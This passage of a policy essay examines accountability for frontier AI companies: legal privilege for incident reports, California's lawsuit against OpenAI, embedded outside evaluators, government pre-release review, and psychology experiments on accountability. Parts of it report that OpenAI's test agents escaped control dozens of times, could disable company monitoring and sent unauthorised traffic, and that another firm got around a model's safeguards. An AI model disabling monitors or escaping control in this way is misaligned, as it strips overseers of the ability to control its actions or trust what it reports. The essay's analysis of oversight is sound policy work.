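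California may soon require wider incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on November 18 that include it, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). Without protection, the people reporting could word their reports to avoid blame rather than to explain what happened.

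### Candid documents in court

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Some of the complaint's evidence came from OpenAI, including its admission to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also cites OpenAI's own reports that internal agents could disable the company's monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

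The state also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, although a cautious lawyer might conclude from the case that the company should have published less. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and the complaint alleges that it refused to give investigators the details of the rest. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. The case is too new to show whether companies will respond by disclosing more or by writing less down.

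Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people in cybersecurity and found that lawyers often take charge of investigations into ordinary computer break-ins to keep the findings confidential. Some lawyers tell investigators not to write a final report, so the company's own engineers may never learn exactly what went wrong.

American medicine has a more direct solution. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a specialist safety organisation, and a patient who sues usually can't obtain that analysis. The patient can still question the doctors and get medical and other ordinary records, even if the hospital sent copies to the organisation.

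The same distinction would work fairly well for AI. A company's frank review after an incident could be privileged, while test results, computer logs and messages stayed available to a court. A risk assessment written before release is a harder case. Fear of lawsuits may well make the assessment less candid, but it is also evidence of what the decision-maker knew, much as a surgeon's notes are. If it were privileged, a court could not tell an honest misjudgment from a reckless one, and careful executives would lose their best defence. It seems better to keep such assessments from the public but let courts see them. California already accepts confidential summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, and exempts those summaries from its public records law.

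### Protecting the report without excusing the act

Protection from blame could also protect negligence. A company could label every embarrassing document a safety review, or report a violation quickly to escape the penalty. People who bear the risk also have a claim to know what happened to them. In 2004, about four in five Florida voters backed a constitutional amendment giving patients access to hospitals' records of harmful incidents, although hospitals argued that secrecy encouraged doctors to be frank.

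Denmark publishes an annual aviation report without names. Leaving out names works in a country with more than 6,000 aviation licences and about 1,700 aircraft. An AI scheme could also hide an engineer's name, but readers could often guess the employer, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

The best reply is that immunity can cover a report without covering the act it describes. U.S. airlines run their own reporting programs with the FAA, in which a committee decides whether to accept each report. If the committee rejects a report, the employee loses the promised leniency and the protection from disclosure, under the statute reproduced in the FAA's *AC 120-66C Appendix B*. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that even when the committee accepts a report, the airline can discipline the employee if it has other evidence, such as a complaint from an air traffic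 controller.

An AI company could similarly promise its engineers that it won't use their reports against them, though it may act on what it finds elsewhere. It shouldn't extend the waiver of penalties to the executive who approves a release, because that choice is deliberate and a good decision record gives enough protection to someone who made an honest mistake.

The distinction only works if there is other evidence. Controllers and radar can catch a pilot who says nothing, but the evidence of what an AI agent did in a test is mostly on the company's own computers. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. So a law that protects incident reports should also require companies to preserve the underlying logs and let investigators read them.

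## The case for outside reviewers who can stop a decision

Supporters of outside review want independent people to see the evidence before a company releases a model, and to have the power to stop the release. Investigators who read the company's logs after an accident are too late to prevent it. Supporters also argue that nobody with a stake in a release should have the final say on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this principle with football, where players don't call their own fouls. An executive can keep a good decision record, make honest forecasts and sign the decision personally, yet still want the launch to go ahead because investors expect it.

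Publishing more doesn't remove the problem, because the company still picks what to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### From seeing to stopping

A reviewer who can only see the evidence has to persuade the company in private, while one who can also publish findings can warn customers, investors and legislators. The power to delay a release gives a reviewer time to finish the review. If the reviewer can stop the release, the company no longer has the final decision.

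| Who reviews | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that Anthropic hires to check its compliance | See | They judge only whether the company followed its procedures |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Publish | The company can remove confidential evidence |
| US and British government institutes | See, before release | Companies take part voluntarily |
| European Commission | Stop | It doesn't have to approve a model before release |
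| US administration | Stop | It has no set procedure for deciding |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Stop | Companies would have to agree to it by contract |

A government can have the power to stop a model without having examined it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit. But the order that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 did not come from such a test. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

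Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and can't block their release. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and can examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under the European code of practice, companies commit to bringing in independent evaluators before releasing their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

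### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and the first result is the four groups OpenAI announced in November.

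Six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to leave out sensitive information.

That exception turned out to be large in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

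Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had held back nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The two exercises covered different subjects, and the speed of a company's research is an obvious trade secret. Still, evaluators with deeper access may learn more but be able to disclose less of it, so readers have to trust the evaluators instead of the company.

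Outside evaluation improves accountability if the evaluators are willing to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic didn't have to do anything in response.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is close to useless, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who lived with or was dating someone under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges wrote a month before the six evaluators moved in, but nothing in the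 published terms resolves his objection that METR's authority is revocable.

Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust AI products, whether or not it owns shares.

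The American government has encouraged these arrangements without requiring them. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu summed up the message to companies as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

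### What bank supervisors have

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because some bank supervisors work alongside the staff they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan copies this placement but leaves out what makes the supervisors effective. A bank supervisor's pay comes from the state or from a levy on all banks, so no single bank can cut it off. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step. The supervisor also has powers such as freezing a product, blocking a dividend or making the bank raise more capital.

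There is good experimental evidence that it matters who pays auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results can't all be attributed to independent pay. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging a safety argument, so an AI auditor has more room to be lenient without lying.

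Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit at each stage. The team could stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain capability level, and agents operating outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

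The list covers training and internal use, where an embedded evaluator has the biggest advantage over someone who receives only a finished model. It would also have to be specific, because a company could otherwise agree to a supervisor and then set the thresholds so high that nothing ever reached the supervisor.

This supervision could begin without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. AI companies could similarly give a supervisor these powers by contract. But a company that would lose years of work if stopped could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. A company that signed alone would also fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore bring the stops into force only once a set number of laboratories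 had signed, and they expect that lasting supervision will need legislation.

### Time to build and time to check

The power to stop a decision is of little use if reviewers are still examining last year's model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of model took to go from the start of training to being ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to review it. The reviewers would decide what the review would cover before starting it. They would have to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

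Suppose a company completes a new model every four months, and a single team needs six months to review each one. If the first model is ready in month 0, the team finishes reviewing the fourth in month 24, a year after that model was ready and just as the company completes its seventh. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog review debt. Anthropic's longer studies of biological risk had already fallen behind its models by February.

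The comparison is only a warning sign. In the example, a second review team would remove the backlog without making any review quicker, and a slow review can still be a bad one. Companies could manipulate both numbers by starting the building clock late or narrowing the review, so the proposal would have the supervisor keep the clocks. The company would also state in advance which tests and unresolved questions it must deal with before the next step. This rule seems more useful than the two numbers because it determines when the backlog requires a pause.

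### Powers given away and powers unused

Outside supervision has failed badly in industries that have much more experience of it than AI does. The FAA allowed Boeing employees to certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The plane's new software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died.

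Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly treat the case as a warning against letting a manufacturer check its own product, but the FAA still had the power to ground the aircraft. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people in March 2019, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

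The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, supervised Credit Suisse itself rather than delegating the job to the bank. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA afterwards asked for more powers, including the power to fine banks and a senior managers regime like Britain's.

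FINMA's hesitation is understandable, because closing a large bank can start the panic that the supervisor wants to prevent. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem when they dismissed Altman. Threatening to use such a destructive power is also ineffective if nobody dares to use it. An AI supervisor would need smaller powers, such as holding a release for two weeks, limiting it to certain customers or keeping a company's agents inside their test environment. A supervisor who has used these several times can more credibly threaten to block a release altogether.

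### Government review before release

Third Way, a centrist American think tank, published Sexton's proposal for mandatory review in August 2026. Before releasing one of the most powerful models in the United States, a company would need an independent judgment that the model was safe. Decisions to block a model would expire and be as reversible as possible. People who defend critical infrastructure could get access before the general public. Sexton compares this with how the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

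CAISI could do the reviewing, or the government could license private firms called Independent Verification Organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would use private firms. If one of them found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. If nobody raises an alarm, the model is released. The AI companies would also pay the firms that audit them, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

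Amodei supports some form of compulsion. In June he said the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and the legislation he proposed in his November essay also covers embedded evaluators. A company's support for being regulated is welcome but doesn't prove that the regulation is good, since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of oversight more easily than their smaller rivals.

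Delay is the most common objection to outside reviewers who can stop a decision. AI companies release new models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved only in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

The earlier example of the official and the executive helps show when a veto is worth the delay. If a release needs both to agree, the official's 1% threshold always applies rather than the executive's 50%. The official's veto saves 20 units when it stops a model with a 30% risk and wastes 5 when it stops one with a 5% risk. If the two disagree only about these two kinds of model, the veto does more good than harm when more than one in five of the models has the 30% risk. A veto also can't help when a company needlessly holds back a safe model. Its value therefore depends heavily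 on whether the reviewer's threshold is sensible.

A deadline would limit the delay, but legislators would have to decide what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will approve models it hasn't examined, and if it counts as refusal, the agency will hold up the whole industry. A limited release to selected customers might be a reasonable default, since the company could begin to earn money while the reviewers finished.

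A second worry is that politics could influence these decisions. In Sexton's view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's, but the government treated it very differently. Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War, and he asks whether officials would have acted on a similar call about OpenAI's model. Outsiders could not tell, because no evaluation was published. Private verifiers might reduce political influence somewhat, but under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still make the final decision. Opponents of mandatory review can reasonably fear that it would give such appointees more power. Sexton replies that they already have that power, because the government can stop a model today without following any set process.

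Expertise is also scarce. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. By comparison, Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture. Many of the people who can do the work have worked for an AI company or may do so later. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers partly because it could not employ enough of its own, and an AI regulator short of staff would be tempted to rely on AI companies in the same way. Private verifiers might hire more easily, but they would have more trouble than a government agency getting classified information about threats.

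Reviewers would still depend on the company for information. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions as people make them and speak directly to employees. This makes them harder to mislead than someone reading a finished report. But they might still misunderstand what they see, since OpenAI's own engineers took two months to understand what their agents' unauthorised traffic meant.

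### Who checks the reviewer

A reviewer who can stop a release is also making a risk decision, and can make it defensively. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no checker is final, because another can always follow. Their rules for the supervisor address the problem about as well as any available.

The supervisor would need to meet a stated standard of evidence before stopping anything. An emergency stop would last only briefly unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. If someone overrode a stop, the supervisor would publish that person's name and reasons. Published reasons would also have helped in June, when neither Anthropic's customers nor its rivals could tell what would satisfy the government.

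The supervisor would also record decisions not to act, and someone else would review them. This may be the most valuable of the rules because inaction is easy to overlook. It would have required a named FAA official to explain in writing in December 2018, before the second accident, why the 737 MAX could keep flying despite the estimate of 15 crashes. The official might still have made the same choice.

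To limit conflicts of interest, reviewers would also serve fixed terms, declare any financial interests and wait a set time before taking a job at a laboratory they had supervised. A long wait would make it less tempting to please a future employer but would also deter some of the few people qualified for the work. A supervisory body that wants both independence and expertise will probably have to pay salaries much closer to AI companies' than regulators usually do.

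## Whether timing and audience change how people think

All five views assume that people decide differently when they expect to explain their decisions. Experiments since the 1970s support this, but whether the decisions get better or worse depends on details that a company could easily overlook. The two most important are whether people have already committed to a position when they start to weigh the evidence, and whether they know what their audience wants to hear.

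### Conforming, anticipating objections and digging in

The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes three ways of coping with accountability. He assumes that people want approval and would rather not think harder than they must. Someone who knows the audience's opinion and hasn't yet taken a position can adopt that opinion. Someone who doesn't know the audience's opinion has to anticipate objections, which means taking other points of view seriously. Someone who has already taken a position would look weak by abandoning it, so they look for reasons it was right.

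In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three responses with 325 participants. The topics were affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, tuition fees at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The experimenters promised some participants anonymity. They told the others to expect a taped conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant. They described this person as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or said nothing about the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the four policies, and the rest rated the policies first.

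Two coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. One who felt torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. Scores above 3 required some explanation of how the conflicting considerations fit together.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
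|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Attitude ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Among the people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience gave more liberal ratings and those expecting a conservative one gave more conservative ratings. Those who didn't know what to expect thought in the most complex way. Among the people who rated the policies first, accountability instead made their thoughts simpler and more one-sided.

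Both groups knew before rating anything that they would have to explain themselves, so early warning was not enough. A company could tell its safety reviewers months ahead that the board will question them and still lose the benefit if they have to start the form by entering a recommendation. However, the researchers saw only what the second group wrote after committing themselves, and some people in that group may have silently considered both sides beforehand.

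People conformed to a known audience only when they had time to think, although the researchers had expected conformity to be almost automatic. Those who conformed had apparently imagined how the other person saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. A safety reviewer who spends weeks considering why the chief executive wants a launch may likewise come to agree sincerely, which would be harder to detect than flattery.

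The differences are reliable but small. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2, below the level at which a writer clearly recognises two sides. The experiment also couldn't show that more complex thinking led to better judgments, because nobody can mark an opinion on the death penalty right or wrong.

### Knowing before seeing the evidence

Two other experiments come closer to measuring the quality of a judgment. In 1983, Tetlock asked 72 students to act as jurors in a murder case. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half suggesting guilt and half innocence, in one of three orders. The order should not have affected their verdict. But students who didn't expect to explain themselves gave too much weight to what they read first, and so did students who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to. Those who knew beforehand avoided this error and remembered more of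 the evidence.

Tetlock concluded that accountability had changed how the students took in the evidence, and that demanding reasons later couldn't undo a first impression. This is plausible, but he tested three orders of evidence and three levels of accountability, with only about eight students in each combination.

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 questions on a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Some knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions, some found out only after seeing the first 16 answers, and some remained anonymous. Those who knew from the start made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

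This is the more useful result for AI companies, whose staff also have to estimate what they haven't seen from a limited set of tests. A company that asks for the reasoning behind a risk rating only after an accident may learn something, but too late to improve the rating.

### Failing projects and sceptical boards

An earlier decision can also commit people to a course of action. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between a company's two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the others took over from an executive who had already chosen. They then learned how that division had performed and divided another $20 million. When it had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

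Frederick Fox and Staw added pressure from above in 1979. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise the results, people put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Many critics of AI companies want executives to face this combination. It might make an executive more careful before a model's first release, but slower to admit afterwards that releasing it was a mistake.

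The evidence from these famous experiments is weaker than their reputation suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, one that failed in 2021 and one that produced mixed results in 2022. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Responsibility for a choice probably makes people cling to it in some circumstances, but the $4 million gap is a poor measure of how strong the effect is.

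One remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*. They found no support for another proposed remedy, reducing the risk that the project would fail. An AI company could therefore have one named person approve a model's release and another decide whether to withdraw it. Each decision would still have a single owner, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want. The second person would need to be senior enough to overrule the first and shouldn't have backed the release.

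### What the audience has to be like

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research up to the late 1990s. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), they concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate judgment
- cares about how they reach it rather than about getting a particular answer
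- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Each condition prevents an easier way of coping. People can't copy an opinion they don't know. They have little reason to be right if the audience only wants agreement, and they can satisfy an ignorant audience with a plausible story. If they think the questions are none of the audience's business, they may resent being asked and do the minimum. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience, and said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

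Few of the people to whom AI companies answer meet all five conditions. METR's evaluators are well informed and have a good reason to ask, but anyone who has read their published reviews can guess much of what they think. Directors may have no fixed view of a particular model, but they usually know far less about it than the staff do. Newspapers and courts tend to take an interest after something has gone wrong. Expert colleagues from another team may come closest. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2017) seem to favour a similar solution for American schools, recommending that policymakers rely more on professional accountability after years of judging schools mainly by test results.

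Lerner and Tetlock assembled their list from many separate experiments, so it doesn't establish that every condition is necessary or which matters most. Some studies have also failed to find the benefit of an audience whose opinion is unknown. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, participants rated other people's performance and expected a supervisor to review the ratings. Those who knew the supervisor's opinion were less accurate, but those who didn't know it still didn't think in the more complex way that the theory predicts. Hiding the audience's opinion may therefore prevent some loss of accuracy without making people's thinking more complex.

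### Too much attention to irrelevant details

Thinking harder doesn't always help, because people can focus on irrelevant evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student named Robert. Each participant was told either that he studied 3 hours a week or that he studied 31. Some also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In earlier checks, at least 80% of students had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades.

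The average grade at the university was about 3.0, and the experimenters told participants to predict 3.0 if they had no useful information. The table gives the average distance between their predictions and 3.0.

| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
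| Hours and evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant details moved everyone's predictions closer to the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. People who expected to explain themselves in a taped interview moved more than 80% of the way back to the average, compared with about 45% for the others. In the interview group, facts about tennis and dating shifted predictions almost as much as real evidence that Robert was a different kind of student from what his hours suggested.

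Caution doesn't explain this, because accountable people made slightly bolder predictions than the others when they knew only Robert's hours, and clearly bolder ones when further evidence supported them. The written comments suggest that accountable people were trying to use every detail they were given. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. The same pattern appeared when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

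The participants had some excuse, since people usually assume that a researcher wouldn't mention something without a reason. But readers of a risk report make the same assumption. In a report of hundreds of pages, descriptions of the company's procedures may make an alarming test result seem much less serious, and a conscientious reader who expects to be questioned may be the most affected. Someone who knows the subject should therefore remove the padding before the reviewers see the report, and list what they removed so that others can check.

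Professionals may be less vulnerable. In 1997, Vicky Hoffman and James Patton found that irrelevant information also diluted auditors' judgments of fraud risk, but accountability didn't make this worse. Accountability made the auditors more inclined to assume the risk was high.

### Professionals with different bosses

Accountability can also lead colleagues to weigh the same evidence differently. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, recruited staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They first judged each advertisement privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like the advertisement. The account managers and researchers worked for people who valued data, while the creative staff worked for people who valued intuition. When they expected to justify their predictions, the account managers and researchers gave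 the research more weight and the creative staff gave it less.

In an AI company, the safety team and the product team answer to managers who value different things. If each team has to justify its estimate to its own manager, the two estimates may move further apart, and the committee reconciling them will learn more about the company's internal politics than about the model. Having both teams justify their estimates to the same audience would reduce this problem.

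Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. This conflicts with Tetlock and Kim's finding on calibration and with the grades experiment, in which accountable students were slightly less confident. The advertising staff knew their bosses' preferences and had already formed an opinion of each advertisement. Tetlock's theory predicts that people in these circumstances will defend their own side. But accountable staff did better than the students in one respect, because they relied more on their own judgment when the research was of little use.

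### From students to officials

In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. About 83% of the experiments took place in laboratories and 73% used students. The effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals, so the figures from Tetlock's experiments are more likely to overstate than understate the effects an AI company could expect.

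Almost all of these experiments also lasted a single session. A participant who expects one conversation with a stranger has no chance to learn what the stranger likes. Reviewers who present to the same board every quarter will learn its preferences within a year or so, and may learn how little preparation is enough to satisfy it. Field studies have produced less consistent results. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, found 57 studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998. Some linked accountability to job satisfaction and others to tension at work.

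The most relevant later experiment, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022), adapted Tetlock's murder case for Dutch regulators. Participants estimated the chance that the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation had mismanaged it. They read nine pieces of evidence against him and nine in his favour, without taking notes. Regulators made half as many mistakes as students in recalling the evidence, but they gave too much weight to whatever they had read last, if anything slightly more than the students did.

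Schillemans's first two attempts to make people feel accountable failed because participants overlooked or ignored the written notice that someone would assess their judgments. For the third attempt, he recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors. Those who expected this recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, although they didn't reason in a more integrated way. The result is encouraging because the participants make such judgments for a living. The two failures are also relevant to companies, which could easily announce an accountability rule in a policy document that their staff barely read.

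Regulators also answer to several people at once. In an experiment by Accountable Governance, a Dutch research project on public officials, 270 regulators faced demands from one or more overseers. When the demands conflicted, the regulators became more likely to ask for help and to put off the decision. Having several overseers affected them less than the conflict did. In another of the project's experiments, British and Dutch officials chose whose demands to put first, and the consequences they expected mattered most. An employee who answers to both an outside evaluator and a chief executive who decides promotions will probably pay more attention to the chief executive.

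### When everyone knows what the chief executive wants

In most release reviews, the staff know that the chief executive wants to launch. Tetlock's experiments suggest that staff who haven't yet formed a view will move towards supporting the launch, and that those who have already recommended it will defend their recommendation. Asking them to justify their conclusions more thoroughly to the chief executive may lengthen their arguments without changing their conclusions.

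Reviewers can't forget a chief executive's known preference, but the company can change who reads their work and when. Each reviewer could write down the evidence on both sides before giving a recommendation or a probability, and before the company announces a launch date. The reviewer would then explain this analysis to someone outside the reporting line who knows the subject and has expressed no view on the model. The chief executive would see the analysis only after the reviewer had submitted it, and couldn't ask for changes.

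A reader whose views the reviewer doesn't know may be hard to find in a small industry where most experts have published their opinions. A company could instead appoint two readers, one known to be cautious and one known to favour quick releases, and draw lots between them after the reviewer has finished, so that the reviewer has to prepare for both. Nobody seems to have tried this. The Dutch regulators' reaction to conflicting demands suggests that some reviewers would stall, so the company should set a deadline.

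The same reasoning applies to the person making the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer tell the board after they have decided. Knowing in advance that they will have to do this may encourage them to think carefully. But by the time they talk to the board, they have committed to a choice and have the most reason to defend it. Talking to the board beforehand would be more useful, provided the directors asked questions before revealing their own opinions.

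Tetlock and Mellers argued that intelligence agencies should test such accountability arrangements in controlled, phased field trials before relying on them. An AI company has too few releases for such a trial, but it could use the smaller documents that staff review every week, such as test reports and incident classifications. The organisers would plant realistic flaws in some documents, such as a test that used an outdated version of the model, and add irrelevant material to others. They would decide at random whether each reviewer knows what the reader of the review wants to hear, and whether the reviewer makes a recommendation before or after writing the analysis. They would remove the planted flaws before anyone relied on the documents.

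The organisers would count the planted flaws that reviewers found and the false alarms they raised about sound documents. They need to count false alarms because a reviewer who objects to everything will also find every flaw. Suppose reviewers who know the reader's preference find 50% of the flaws and the others find 65%. The trial would need about 170 flawed documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few reviewers handled most of them. Several companies could reach that number together. The trial should also run for at least a year, because reviewers may stop preparing for an unknown reader once they have met a few undemanding ones.

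## Whether process or outcome accountability gives better judgments

Reviewers may prepare more carefully for an informed reader whose views they don't know, but their company still has to choose whether to judge them on their reasoning (process accountability) or their accuracy (outcome accountability). Psychologists have compared the two since the 1990s. Most of the early results favoured process accountability, but the largest and longest experiment favoured outcome accountability.

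### Early support for process

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had participants judge other people's attitudes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) summarise the results in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Participants who had to justify their methods were no more accurate overall, but they were better calibrated in one experiment and better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones in another. They also made more use of irrelevant information, as did the students who let Robert's tennis affect their predictions of his grades.

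Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability gave people a reason to succeed but no guidance on how to do it. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected to justify how they decided put less extra money into a losing project, while those who had to answer for the results tended to put in more. If this finding were reliable, it would be a strong argument for process accountability when an AI company decides whether to withdraw a model.

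However, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat the study. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They tried again with more people and stronger accountability, and again found no effect.

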